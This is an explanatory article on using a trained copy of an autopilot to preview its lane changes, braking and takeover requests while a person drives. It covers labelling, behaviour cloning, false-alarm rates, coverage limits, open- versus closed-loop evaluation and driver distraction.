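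*Autoregressive Meta-Actions for Unified Controllable Trajectory Generation* (2025) requires at least 1.75 metres of sideways movement, half the width of a 3.5-metre lane, before counting a lane change. A company can search back through the recording for the start of the movement, but if the car was already wandering within its lane, the exact start is a matter of judgement. If the labels start two seconds late, the delegate's messages will too, and the driver may conclude that the target is slow to react.

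Rules for cleaning data can also remove behaviour that drivers should know about. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026), a study of motorway traffic, treats two lane changes in opposite directions within five seconds as probable noise. It also counts a lane change only if the vehicle stays in the new lane until the recording ends. An autopilot that pulls out and then swings back would produce this pattern. If a delegate were trained using the same rules, the preview would show that autopilot staying in its lane.

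### What a short list of manoeuvres leaves out

Under Zheng and colleagues' rules, a car that eases from 72 to 63 km/h over five seconds is labelled "decelerate". So is a car that brakes from 72 km/h to a standstill in the same time, because "stop" applies only to a car that hardly moves throughout the five seconds. A driver who gets the message "slow down" therefore can't tell whether the target would slow slightly or stop. Shen and colleagues accept this limitation. Their prototype reports only when an action starts, and they leave subtler behaviour, such as how softly the car would brake, to later research.

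How much this matters depends on what the driver wants to learn. A coarse list can show whether the car will brake for an obstacle at all, which is what drivers needed to know in the Volvo experiments. An owner worried about phantom braking needs more detail than that, because they want to know how hard the car slows down.

*Trajectory-to-Action Pipeline (TAP)* (Harder and Behl, 2025) describes a more detailed vocabulary with four levels, designed for comparing automated vehicles. The coarsest level has three labels for direction and three for speed, while the finest divides turns into gradual, medium and aggressive. But even the finest level sorts braking by the car's speed rather than by how hard it brakes.

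Bao and colleagues use 16 labels for sideways movement and six for speed. They distinguish a "nudge", in which the car shifts within its lane to avoid an obstacle, from "lane borrowing", in which it briefly uses the next lane. Someone who drives past parked cars every day would probably want to know which to expect. DenseEgo, the team's model for recognising actions in video, mistook 44 per cent of the left lane-borrowing clips for nudges, although the test included only 25 such clips.

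More detail also makes the manoeuvre harder to predict. Zheng and colleagues tried replacing a single five-second speed label with a separate label for each second, which raised the number of different patterns in their training data from 4 to 221. Given the correct detailed labels, the model planned a path that ended closer to where the expert had driven. This advantage disappeared when the model had to predict the labels itself, so the team kept the single five-second label.

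A delegate could avoid some of this by describing speed and direction separately. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), annotators describe each driving decision with at most one label for speed and one for direction. A delegate that did the same could announce "change left" and "slow down" together without a separate name for the combination. The company could then add "gently" or "hard" to the braking message alone, which would help with the worry about phantom braking and give the delegate only one extra distinction to learn.

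### Training the copy

Once the company has labels, it can train the delegate by behaviour cloning, a common form of imitation learning that treats copying as ordinary prediction. Adapting the objective that Chen and colleagues give, the company looks for

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,y_t)\sim D}\left[\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_t),\,y_t\big)\right], \qquad y_t = g\big(a_{t:t+k},\,o_{t:t+k}\big)$$

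As before, $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, and $a_{t:t+k}$ is the target's control outputs from time $t$ to $t+k$. The labelling rule $g$ turns those outputs, together with the observations from the same few seconds, into a named manoeuvre $y_t$. The delegate $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, receives only $o_t$, so it has to predict the manoeuvre before the data used to label it exist. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from the label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the recorded data $D$. Training searches for the parameters $\theta^{*}$ that minimise the average loss.

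In the simplest case, the loss is 0 when the announcement matches the label and 1 when it doesn't. The average loss is then the share of moments at which the two differ, so a loss of 0.03 means 97 per cent agreement. This agreement equals the delegate's fidelity only if the labels are correct. If $g$ mistakes a curve for a lane change, a delegate that makes the same mistake has a loss of 0 at that moment. The company therefore has to compare a sample of announcements with video of what the target did.

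Chen and colleagues describe two common problems with behaviour cloning. One is covariate shift, in which a copy meets situations that its training data didn't cover. A copy that drives can cause this itself, because a small steering error puts the car somewhere the target would never have been, and the copy is more likely to make another error there. A delegate never steers, so its errors can't build up this way, but the driver may still take the car into situations the target would have avoided.

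The other problem, causal confusion, is more serious for a delegate. It occurs when a copy relies on a false correlation between its inputs and the original's actions. Suppose the target always switches on the indicator two seconds before changing lanes, and the recordings include the state of the indicator. The delegate can then do very well in tests by announcing a lane change whenever the indicator is on. But in the owner's car, the owner operates the indicator, so the delegate would announce the owner's plans as if they were the target's.

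Recent driving models show signs of a related weakness. Zheng and colleagues give three examples in which an earlier model, RAP, planned to stay almost still at a green light, apparently because the car had been standing still. A delegate with the same weakness would tend to show the autopilot continuing whatever the human driver was just doing. Leaving out inputs that result from the target's own decisions would help, but those inputs include the car's recent speed, which a delegate can hardly do without.

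### Takeover requests and false alarms

The target issues takeover requests explicitly, so they are easy to label. But they are rare, which makes them hard to predict, and some may depend on things the delegate doesn't observe, such as a fault in the target's hardware.

Suppose a preview covers 10,000 decision moments, and the target would issue a takeover request at 20 of them. The delegate correctly announces 99 per cent of those requests and falsely announces one at 1 per cent of the other moments.

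| | Target would request a takeover | Target would carry on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate announces a takeover | 19.8 | 99.8 | 119.6 |
| Delegate stays silent | 0.2 | 9,880.2 | 9,880.4 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{19.8}{19.8 + 99.8} \approx 0.17$$

The driver gets about 20 true alerts and 100 false ones, so only about one alert in six is right. Ordinary moments outnumber takeover requests 499 to 1, and even a 1 per cent error rate on the ordinary moments produces far more alerts than the requests do. For at least half of the alerts to be right, the delegate must give false alerts at no more than about 0.2 per cent of ordinary moments.

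A single fidelity figure hides this. A delegate that never announced a takeover would be right at 9,980 of the 10,000 moments, or 99.8 per cent, which is better than the delegate in the example, but it would be useless to a driver who wanted to know when the new software will hand back control. A company that publishes a fidelity figure should therefore give one for each manoeuvre, along with the share of alerts that are false.

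Because the target isn't running, the driver can't tell a false alert from a true one. A hundred false alerts would make the target look much less capable than it is, and the owner might decide not to install a good update. Missed requests make the target look more capable than it is, which encourages over-reliance. The company can reduce false alerts by having the delegate announce a takeover only when it is more certain, but the delegate will then miss more real requests.

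Another remedy is to alert the driver only when the delegate predicts a takeover at two moments in a row. This would cut the false-alert rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 if errors were independent, but they probably aren't. Two moments half a second apart look almost the same, so whatever misleads the delegate at the first will probably mislead it at the second.

Bao and colleagues' results suggest that rare events would be a problem in practice too. Their collection has 45,060 segments of driving straight in a lane and only 46 right merges. DenseEgo mislabelled only 0.9 per cent of the straight segments in the test, but this comes to about 57 false alarms, compared with 240 real lane changes. Its average accuracy on the seven rarest sideways actions was 44.2 per cent, though this figure is rough because the test had only 66 examples of them. DenseEgo also had an easier job than a delegate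 would, since it labelled actions that the video already showed.

Training on rare actions more often helps a little. When Bao and colleagues stopped doing this, accuracy on rare actions fell from 44.2 to 41.5 per cent in the test, and from 40.3 to 28.2 per cent on a separate dataset. But the score for common sideways actions rose from 82.7 to 85.9 out of 100. For a delegate, it seems worth giving up some accuracy on routine manoeuvres to catch more of the rare ones, because an owner can learn the routine ones in a day or two.

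### Neural networks and decision trees

The delegate could be a neural network, which reaches each decision through millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow, or something a person can read, such as a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends in an answer. For example, if the car ahead is less than 30 metres away and at least 15 km/h slower, and the left lane is clear, the delegate announces "change to the left lane". Anyone can follow this reasoning and see what would have changed the result.

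A company can train a decision tree to copy a neural network, a process researchers call distillation. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published an early example, a method called VIPER. They trained decision trees to copy neural networks on tasks such as the video game Pong, and gave more weight to situations in which a wrong move would do the most harm. A carmaker could use similar weighting to make a missed takeover count for more than a missed lane change.

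A decision tree is easy to read only while it is small. If each path through the tree has at most four yes-or-no questions, there are at most 16 endings, which fit on one page. With ten questions per path there can be 1,024, and few people would read them all. But a real autopilot may respond to the width of the lane, a cyclist's position and the brake lights two cars ahead, and a tree with 16 endings must leave out most of this. A bigger tree matches the autopilot more closely but is harder to read.

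A tree also needs named inputs, such as the distance to the next car. A camera image consists of millions of pixels, and a reader learns nothing from a question about the brightness of one pixel. Another system must first find the vehicles and lanes, and any errors it makes carry over to the tree.

Zheng and colleagues' labelling method shows the limits of readable rules in current driving research. Four short rules are enough for speed. For sideways movement, rules cover only the obvious cases, and the team had to use camera images for the rest. Harder and Behl used only readable rules, but their rules describe a path the car has already driven, whereas a delegate has the more difficult task of predicting the path.

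A delegate used for previews should usually put fidelity ahead of readability, because the driver sees only the message and never the model behind it. A readable delegate that is wrong more often could do harm, since a clear reason makes a wrong prediction more convincing. Readability is more useful to the company's engineers or to a regulator, who could check a decision tree for strange rules, though a strange rule might be a fault in the delegate rather than in the autopilot. Some researchers instead build driving systems that use named concepts internally, which avoids the need for a separate readable copy.

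### The accuracy that Shen and colleagues assumed

Shen and colleagues didn't test how faithful a delegate can be. In a footnote, they assume that it accurately captures the target, given enough data and computing power, and leave modelling errors and "incorrect abstractions" to future work. They trained an imitation agent to copy the autopilot in their simulator and describe the training as successful, but they give no figure for the agent's fidelity. They left it out of the study because the effect of training error was difficult to control, so participants saw announcements from a substitute without such errors.

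This was a sensible way to test whether a good preview helps people, but the experiments provide no evidence about the errors a real delegate would make. The simulated autopilot could only follow a lane and change lanes, so even a measure of how closely a delegate matched it would provide little evidence about how well one could copy software that drives through a city.

Zheng and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the difficulty. Their model states a manoeuvre and then plans its own path, so the two should be fairly easy to keep consistent. After ordinary training, the path matched the stated manoeuvre 91.3 per cent of the time. In one case, the stated manoeuvre was to accelerate at a green light, but the planned path kept the car almost still. Further training that rewarded agreement raised the match rate to 98.8 per cent. But this training could change the path to fit the stated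 manoeuvre, whereas a company building a delegate has to match the target's existing behaviour.

Running the target itself in the background and translating its plans into words avoids copying errors altogether. Shen and colleagues did something close to this in their workshop paper, where the target served as its own delegate. A car that already has the hardware for the new software could run it this way while the owner drives. If the software plans a path for the next few seconds, rules like Zheng and colleagues' could turn that path into a message, though labelling errors would remain. For an owner deciding whether to install an update, this looks like a better design than the trained copy Shen and colleagues propose, which makes more sense for cars that can't run the target.

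### Cars with different sensors

According to Shen and colleagues, a delegate doesn't need the same sensors as the target. They suggest it could run in a car with no automation, provided the car has some sensors, such as a camera. Someone thinking of buying a new car could then preview its autopilot while driving their old one.

In a 2018 paper on off-road driving by Yunpeng Pan and others, a neural network with cheap on-board sensors learned to copy a controller with better ones. Chen and colleagues describe similar successes in simulation. One system, Roach, first trains a driving agent on a perfect overhead map that no real car would have, then uses that agent's driving to teach a second agent that lacks the map. To make a delegate this way, the company would need recordings from both sets of sensors at the same moments, for example from a test car that carries the target's sensors and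 an ordinary dashboard camera.

These results show that a copy with poorer sensors can learn to drive well, which is different from predicting what the original would do. If the teacher passes a lorry and the student waits behind it, both may be driving well, but a delegate that announced "wait" would be wrong about what the teacher does.

Missing sensors also limit how accurate a delegate can be. Suppose the target comes up behind a slow lorry 100 times. In 70 cases the left lane is clear and the target pulls out. In the other 30 its side and rear cameras detect a car alongside, so it waits. A delegate with only a forward camera gets much the same picture every time. It can do no better than announce "change to the left lane" every time and be wrong in 30 cases. More training data wouldn't help, because the forward camera doesn't show whether there is a car alongside.

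These errors would also mislead drivers about the new autopilot's safety. A driver who can see the car alongside would be told that the autopilot would pull out into it, and would reasonably conclude that the autopilot is dangerous. The error would actually come from the delegate, which had no data from the side of the car. Adding a rear camera would fix this example, but a target may also use a detailed map or the route to the driver's destination. Without the route, a delegate can't tell whether the target would move right for the next exit.

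Wang and colleagues' recordings often lacked some of the car's own signals. Steering was available in 95 per cent of drives, but the brake signal was available in only 57 per cent and the accelerator position in 40 per cent. The steering signal also doesn't carry over easily from one car to another, because the same turn of the wheel produces a different curve in each. Wang and colleagues therefore described sideways movement by the curve the car followed.

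High-level actions make it easier to use the delegate in different vehicles. Chen and colleagues warn that a copy trained to output control signals adapts to the dynamics of one vehicle, which makes it harder to use in others. "Change to the left lane" means the same thing in a van and a sports car, but the right moment to do it may differ because a car that accelerates slowly needs a larger gap. If the delegate runs in an old van, the company has to decide whether the delegate should announce what the target would do with the van's engine or with the engine of the car the driver is thinking of buying.

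## Running the preview while a person drives

A delegate in the car can only respond to situations the driver's driving creates. If the driver hangs back behind a lorry, the delegate announces what the target autopilot would do from there, even if the target would never have hung back. This keeps the preview harmless but limits what the driver can learn.

### One cycle of the preview

The owner from the overnight update is driving to work and comes up behind a slow lorry. The car's sensors produce an observation that the lorry is 60 metres ahead and the left lane is clear. The delegate uses this observation to return a high-level action, "change to the left lane". An optional module estimates the action's consequences. Another module, which Shen and colleagues call the explanation generation module, determines whether the driver should get a message about the action and, if so, produces it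 as an image or speech. The owner then overtakes or stays behind the lorry, the sensors detect the result, and the cycle repeats.

Two equations describe the cycle:

$$a^{\text{ex}}_t = \pi_{\text{delegate}}(o_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = f(o_t, h_t)$$

Here $a^{\text{ex}}_t$ is the action the delegate announces, $h_t$ is the human driver's action, and $f$ describes how the situation on the road changes from one moment to the next. The delegate's action doesn't appear in the second equation, so a bad announcement can't steer the car. For the same reason, the next observation never shows what the announced action would have led to.

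Shen and colleagues built their prototype in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A table next to the driver's view showed an arrow whenever the delegate would change lanes, the only action they considered critical enough to announce. They leave other ways to announce lane changes to later work, including speech, text and augmented reality, which could draw the arrow on the road itself.

Such a strict filter makes a blank display hard to interpret. If the owner brakes for a stationary car, a display that announces only lane changes stays blank whether the target would have braked too or driven into the car.

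A different filter could send a message only when the delegate's action differs from the owner's. The owner would still get a message about the stationary car, because they brake while the delegate returns "keep speed", and they would get many fewer messages in ordinary traffic. But an owner who sees only the differences may overestimate how often the new software would act differently from them.

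### Predicting what an action would lead to

In their workshop paper, Shen and colleagues added a module that predicts failures the target's action might cause. Their prototype estimated collisions from distance and from forward and sideways acceleration, and the display showed the predicted effect beside the action. An owner might learn that the new software would pull out now and would probably hit something.

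The paper gives no formula, but a simple version needs only school physics. Suppose the target would pull out in front of a car that is 20 metres behind in the left lane and travelling 6 m/s faster. If that car's driver slows at a rate of $b$, the gap after $t$ seconds is

$$g(t) = 20 - 6t + \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$$

If the other driver doesn't brake, $b$ is 0 and the cars touch after 3.3 seconds. If the other driver brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks to 11 metres after three seconds and then grows. The value of $b$ used in the module therefore determines whether the preview shows the same lane change as a crash or as a slightly inconsiderate manoeuvre.

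The module also has to assume how long the target would continue an action. Driving software keeps revising its plan, so the target might start to pull out, detect the faster car and move back after a second. If the module assumed that the target would keep steering the same way for three seconds, it would predict a collision that the target would have avoided.

### Fidelity and coverage

Fidelity is how often the delegate's announcement matches what the target would do in the same situation. Coverage concerns which of the situations the target would meet come up in the preview, and it can be poor even when fidelity is perfect.

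Fidelity can suffer when the owner drives differently from whoever drove while the company was recording its training data. A standard result from machine learning limits the damage. It applies when each announcement counts as simply right or wrong. Let $P$ be the mix of situations in the training data and $Q$ the mix in the owner's driving. Then

$$\varepsilon_Q \le \varepsilon_P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

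The two $\varepsilon$ terms are the delegate's error rates on the two mixes, and TV is the total variation distance between the mixes. Any group of situations $A$, such as "following a car at less than 15 metres", makes up some share of each mix. The distance is the largest difference between those two shares that any group can give (the supremum, written "sup"). It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

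To prove this, let $A$ be the group of situations in which the delegate is wrong. $A$'s share of each mix is the delegate's error rate on that mix, so the two error rates can't differ by more than the largest difference between any group's shares of the two mixes.

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives the bound in this form and credits it to Ben-David and others (2010). *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) gives a version that doubles the distance and adds a term for cases where the correct answers differ between the two mixes. That term is zero for a delegate, because the same target supplies the correct answers in both.

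Suppose the delegate is wrong at 3 per cent of moments in the training mix. The owner's driving has the same mix 92 per cent of the time, but in the other 8 per cent the owner follows cars more closely than anyone did in the training data. The distance is 0.08, so the delegate can be wrong at no more than 11 per cent of moments. If it were wrong every time the owner followed that closely, its error rate would be 10.8 per cent, close to the bound. If it were wrong at only a tenth of those moments, the rate would be 3.6 per cent.

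*On the Theoretical Equivalence* points out that the bound is often much too pessimistic, because it allows for all the delegate's errors falling in the worst place. The distance is also hard to estimate. No two camera images are quite the same, so a crude comparison would find almost no overlap between two drivers' recordings of the same road. A company would learn more by testing the delegate on drives by many people.

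The company could also train the delegate on such drives. It would record people driving, run the target on the recordings, and use the target's outputs as labels. This resembles DAgger, which *DriveMLP* (2026) describes as a method where a learner acts, the trainers collect the situations it gets into, and an expert supplies the correct action for each. For a preview, the human driver produces the situations and the target acts as the expert. This brings the training mix closer to the owner's driving, which improves fidelity.

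The labels don't change coverage, because they add the target's answers to situations that people got into but not the situations the target would have got into if it had been driving. Running the target itself as the delegate, as Shen and colleagues did in the workshop version, doesn't change coverage either. Its announcements are then always faithful, but the owner still chooses every situation in which it makes them.

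### A driver who always brakes first

An invented example shows how much this can hide. The owner is driving at 54 km/h (15 m/s) towards a stationary car and brakes 40 metres away from it. The target would wait until 25 metres. To stop from speed $v$ within distance $d$, a car has to slow at a rate of

$$\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

This comes to 2.8 m/s² for the owner and 4.5 m/s² for the target, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road.

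At 40 metres the delegate correctly announces "keep speed". The owner then brakes, and the car is down to 43 km/h at the 25-metre point. If the target brakes only when it needs to slow at 4.5 m/s², it would not brake here either, because a car that slows steadily to a stop needs the same 2.8 m/s² the whole way. A perfectly faithful delegate could therefore go on announcing "keep speed" until the car had almost stopped.

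If the target couldn't detect stationary cars at all, the messages would be the same, so the owner can't tell software that brakes late from software that never brakes, however many times they drive up to a queue of traffic. They could find out more by waiting until 25 metres to brake, but that is the sort of risk a preview should remove.

### One lane change announced six times

The owner can also get too many messages about the same decision. Suppose they follow the lorry for a minute while other cars pass on the left. The target would pull out at the first suitable gap and overtake, but the owner stays behind the lorry, so the delegate is in nearly the same situation at every gap. If there are six suitable gaps, it announces six lane changes, although the target would have made only one. If the left lane were clear for the whole minute and the delegate sent a message every half second,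 the owner would get 120 messages.

An owner who counts these announcements will think the new software changes lanes far more often than it does, and may decide that it is aggressive. A fidelity figure wouldn't reveal this problem, because each announcement is correct when it is made.

The company could limit the delegate to one message per lorry. That would work for this example, but it would hide the behaviour of a target that really does pull out, drop back and try again.

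This example and the braking one are analysis, and Shen and colleagues measured neither effect. In their main experiment, everyone who saw the preview declined to deploy the target. Repeated announcements are one of several possible reasons.

### What rare situations can teach

The preview group predicted lane changes better, and Shen and colleagues suggest this is because the preview let people learn from driving situations that are rare in the real world but reveal a lot about the autopilot. They expect a bigger benefit if drivers can steer the car into situations that interest them. But they also list as a limitation of the framework that the delegate may report actions in situations the target is unlikely to reach, because it considers only the current observation and not how often the target would be there.

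The two views are compatible if the driver distinguishes what the software does in a given situation from how often it does it. The delegate shows the behaviour directly, but its frequency depends on the situations the software's own driving creates. An owner who tailgates might correctly learn that the new software would brake hard at a ten-metre gap, but would be wrong to conclude that it often brakes hard, since it may rarely get that close.

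Some situations are also important despite being rare. A van can cut in and leave the software with a gap it would never have chosen. The owner will also sometimes switch the software on mid-drive, so it will take over in a situation that a person created. A preview covers these handovers well because it shows what the software would do from such a situation.

The company could help drivers with the second question too. It has recordings of the target driving, so it knows roughly how often the target gets within ten metres of another car at speed. The display could mark an announcement as "unusual for this software" when the situation rarely occurs in those recordings. The mark would need explaining, but it might prevent the tailgating owner's mistake.

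### Judging driving software on human drives

An owner who watches a preview is doing a kind of open-loop evaluation in their head. Researchers do this by giving driving software recordings of human driving and scoring the action or path it proposes at each moment. In closed-loop evaluation, the software drives, usually in a simulator, and has to deal with the results of its own decisions. Chen and colleagues warn that open-loop tests don't measure performance in the situations a system meets once it is driving, and don't show whether it can recover after drifting off the human's path.

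Codevilla, López and colleagues found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that two models with identical errors on recorded data could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues reported in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) that scores on recorded data and scores for driving were negatively correlated on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. They compared a decades-old set of rules, which follows the centre of a lane and keeps a safe distance, with a small neural network that receives only the centre line and the car's own recent motion.

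| Planner | Score on recorded human drives | Score when driving in reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules (IDM) | 38 | 77 |
| Small neural network (PDM-Open) | 86 | 54 |

The network has no information about other vehicles, yet it predicted the human's path far better than the rules did. In one scenario that Dauner and colleagues show, the rules put the car in a different lane from the human's, which lowered their score on the recording, but they kept the car on the road. The network put the car in the human's lane, but its small errors added up until the car veered off the road.

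A driver watching a preview of these two planners could easily prefer the wrong one, because the network's choices would seem to match their own nearly all the time. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), one structural reason the two kinds of test disagree is that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives. Chen and colleagues give the example of merging into a turning lane, where it can be fine to go at once or a little later. A driver who merges early may well treat a later merge as an error too.

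More recent measures do better, but how much better depends on the study. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a driving model in CARLA and compared each variant's errors on recorded data with a driving score that combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions. Two measures from earlier research had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. One of their explanations for the weak results is that recorded driving is nearly all uneventful, so good performance in ordinary moments can hide failures in dangerous ones. This applies directly to a commuter with a preview.

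Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found a much closer match. They compared published results for driving systems that other teams had tested both on NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans made from recorded drives, and in a closed-loop benchmark. NAVSIM's score, which considers things such as collisions, staying on the road and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop results across eight systems. Distance from the human's path, which NAVSIM's score ignores, predicted those results poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems that was not statistically significant.

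With only eight systems, one or two exceptions matter a lot. SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and it came third on NAVSIM. It fell to fifth when it had to drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Their study is purely correlational, so this explanation is plausible but untested. They also suggest that slight slowness might grow into failure, as the car misses a green light, waits, falls behind schedule and eventually runs out of time. In a preview, each cautious announcement would look sensible, and the owner wouldn't see the delays add up.

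### Models that plan a turn but can't drive it

The most striking results come from *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether leading research models can turn at a junction. It used 269 turns from three simulators that recreate real drives in realistic images. On NAVSIM's turns, four of the models planned successfully 86 to 95 per cent of the time under a strict rule. The table gives the share of turns that the same four passed under a more relaxed rule when they did the driving.

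| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Gao and colleagues point out that NAVSIM tests only situations that a human driver had reached, or ones close to them. They measured how often garage's plan strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path on frames inside a junction. It did so on 2 to 3 per cent of these frames when garage planned from positions in the human's drive, and on 12 per cent when it drove on from its own positions.

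Small errors in the car's heading were enough to cause a failure. When the team rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance to the junction, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, though only when the rotation was towards one side. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres made almost no difference. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued three.

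If a delegate copied one of these models perfectly, an owner driving the route would get the message "turn left" at the right moment, just before the turn, at every junction. The owner would see no sign in the preview that the software might leave the road halfway round, because their own driving keeps returning the car to positions the software handles well. Even a display of the planned path might not help, since few people would spot an error of two degrees.

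These are research models, and a carmaker's product may turn corners much more reliably. The simulators also account for part of the gap. Five of the seven models had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. These models passed 64 per cent of turns there on average, compared with 36 per cent elsewhere. But Gao and colleagues found that flaws in the simulated images didn't explain the failures.

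The results of Gao and colleagues' attempted fix also support their explanation. They took an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19 per cent of the AlpaSim turns. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51 per cent, and further training while the model drove in the simulator raised it to 76 per cent. When they left out the examples from situations that the model had got itself into, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 points, depending on the simulator.

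Open-loop tests can still give some indication of how well a model drives. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest errors on recorded drives also drove worst, although the model with the smallest errors didn't drive best. The paper suggests that such tests are more informative when the recorded driving is difficult and varied, so an owner has reason to run a preview on an awkward route through town as well as on the motorway. None of these studies involved a person trying to learn from a preview, so they show what information is missing from situations where a person is driving, but not how badly a driver would be misled.

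### Simulating the rest of the manoeuvre

The obvious remedy is to let the target keep driving in a simulation. When the owner brakes at 40 metres, a simulated copy of the car continues under the target's control. If the copy brakes at 25 metres and slows at 6 m/s², it stops with about six metres to spare. If it slows at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car at 18 km/h. The owner would learn what "keep speed" meant. Shen and colleagues' prediction module is a minimal version of this that leaves out the target's later decisions.

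The lane change becomes clearer too. The simulated car pulls out once and passes the lorry, so the owner gets one message instead of six. But the simulated car soon leaves the real one behind. If the lorry is doing 80 km/h and the target would do 110, the simulated car is 500 metres ahead of the lorry after a minute, where the real car's sensors can't detect the traffic. The simulation would have to restart from the real car every few seconds, and each restart would bring back some of the repeated messages.

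The target also needs something to observe. If it works from a list of vehicles and lanes, the car could change their positions in the list. If it works from camera images, it needs new images from places where the real car never was. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) describes DriveArena, a system that generates these images in a loop. The driving software plans a path from an artificial image, the path changes the layout of the scene, and the system uses the new layout to generate the next image. According to the paper, open designs of this kind that researchers can easily connect to driving systems remain limited.

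*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise that takes less computation. The software first plans from the real recording, then plans again from images prepared in advance. These images show the view from positions around where the human driver was four seconds later, at half-metre steps up to two metres to each side and five-metre steps along the road. The positions nearest to where the first plan would have taken the car count most towards the score.

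Across 83 planners, this two-stage score explained about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, a useful but modest improvement on the best open-loop method, which explained about 70 per cent. The planners received perfect information about the road and other vehicles, which no real car has.

Cao and colleagues released their method as the second version of NAVSIM, the version used for the scores in the table of turns. All four models scored between 88.6 and 91.7 on it and still failed many turns. A prepared image near the human's position doesn't show what happens after the software has followed several of its own slightly wrong plans in a row. For a preview, a four-second continuation would probably answer the question about braking, but it may be too short to reveal a failed turn.

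A longer continuation depends more on the simulator. WA-JEPA passed 68 per cent of turns in one simulator and 9 per cent in another. An owner who saw the new software leave a simulated road would need to know whether it would do the same on a real one. *Lao Siji* (2026) argues that when models haven't trained in the simulator that tests them, their scores measure the gap between real and simulated images as much as the quality of the planner.

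Reconstructing a real road in this much detail also takes time and computing power, so the owner would probably see the result after the drive. The car could send the company a few seconds of data from moments when the owner and the delegate disagreed, and the owner could watch the simulated endings that evening. This would improve coverage but be less convenient, because the owner would have to sit down and study recordings, which Shen and colleagues think people won't do. Owners might still find two or three clips from that morning's commute more appealing than a manual.

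### Messages to someone who is driving

Every message competes with the road for the driver's attention, and Shen and colleagues admit that this could raise the risk of an accident. They say the explanation module should prevent this by triggering messages only when they won't be counterproductive. To support this, they cite a 2020 study by Ernestine Fu and others on whether collision-avoidance systems can be too cautious. They don't propose a rule for when the module should trigger a message.

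Shen and colleagues' experiments provide no evidence about the size of the risk. Participants watched three-minute videos and imagined they were passengers. They had nothing to steer, so the researchers couldn't measure how long a driver would look at the arrow, how much harder the driving would feel, or whether a driver would brake later because of a message. A driver who has to watch the lorry, check the mirror and read the display at the same time may learn less from the preview than these participants did.

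At 110 km/h, a car travels about 31 metres while the driver glances at an icon for one second. A spoken preview lets the driver keep watching the road, but "the new software would change to the left lane now" takes about three seconds to say. By then the car has travelled more than 90 metres, and the gap in the left lane may have closed.

The number of messages also matters. In the earlier example of takeover alerts, a delegate with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produced about 120 alerts in 10,000 decision moments. With a decision every half second, that is one alert every 42 seconds on average for an hour and twenty minutes, not counting any announcements of lane changes.

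Timing the messages is especially awkward because the target tends to act when the driver is also busy. A message about overtaking a lorry arrives as the driver approaches it and is deciding whether to overtake. Delaying the message by ten seconds would let the driver concentrate, but they might no longer remember how big the gap was. If the car waits until the next red light, the driver can read safely, but will find it hard to connect a message such as "4 km ago, the new software would have pulled out" with a particular moment. A short clip from the camera would help, though only while the car is stationary.

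The owner might also mistake a message for an instruction. Drivers are used to following spoken directions such as "keep left" or "take the next exit", and "change to the left lane" sounds similar. If the owner obeys, the delegate ends up influencing the car. This would be most dangerous with a delegate that has only a forward camera and can't detect a car alongside. Wording such as "the new software would pull out here" makes the mistake less likely, but it takes longer to read or hear.

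Messages about takeover requests need the most care. The target would probably request a takeover in a difficult situation, such as roadworks with confusing lane markings. The driver is already handling the situation by hand and doesn't need the message to do so. It would be safer for the car to delay the message until the driver has passed the roadworks, even though the preview would then feel less like using the real autopilot.

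To find the best compromise, researchers would have to compare how people drive with and without messages in a simulator with real controls. Shen and colleagues recommend simulators for later studies because they could give more conclusive results than videos. Until someone runs such a study, an owner who tries a preview would be wise to start on a quiet road with messages limited to a few manoeuvres, or to have a passenger read them.

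## What the AutoPreview experiments found

People who watched a three-minute preview of an autopilot's lane changes later predicted its lane changes about half a second more accurately than people who watched the autopilot itself drive. But only ten people took part, and none of them drove. Shen and colleagues reported this kind of comparison in a CHI abstract and a workshop paper, both from 2021. Several figures differ between the two, and it's unclear whether both papers describe the same ten people.

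### Ten people and a three-minute video

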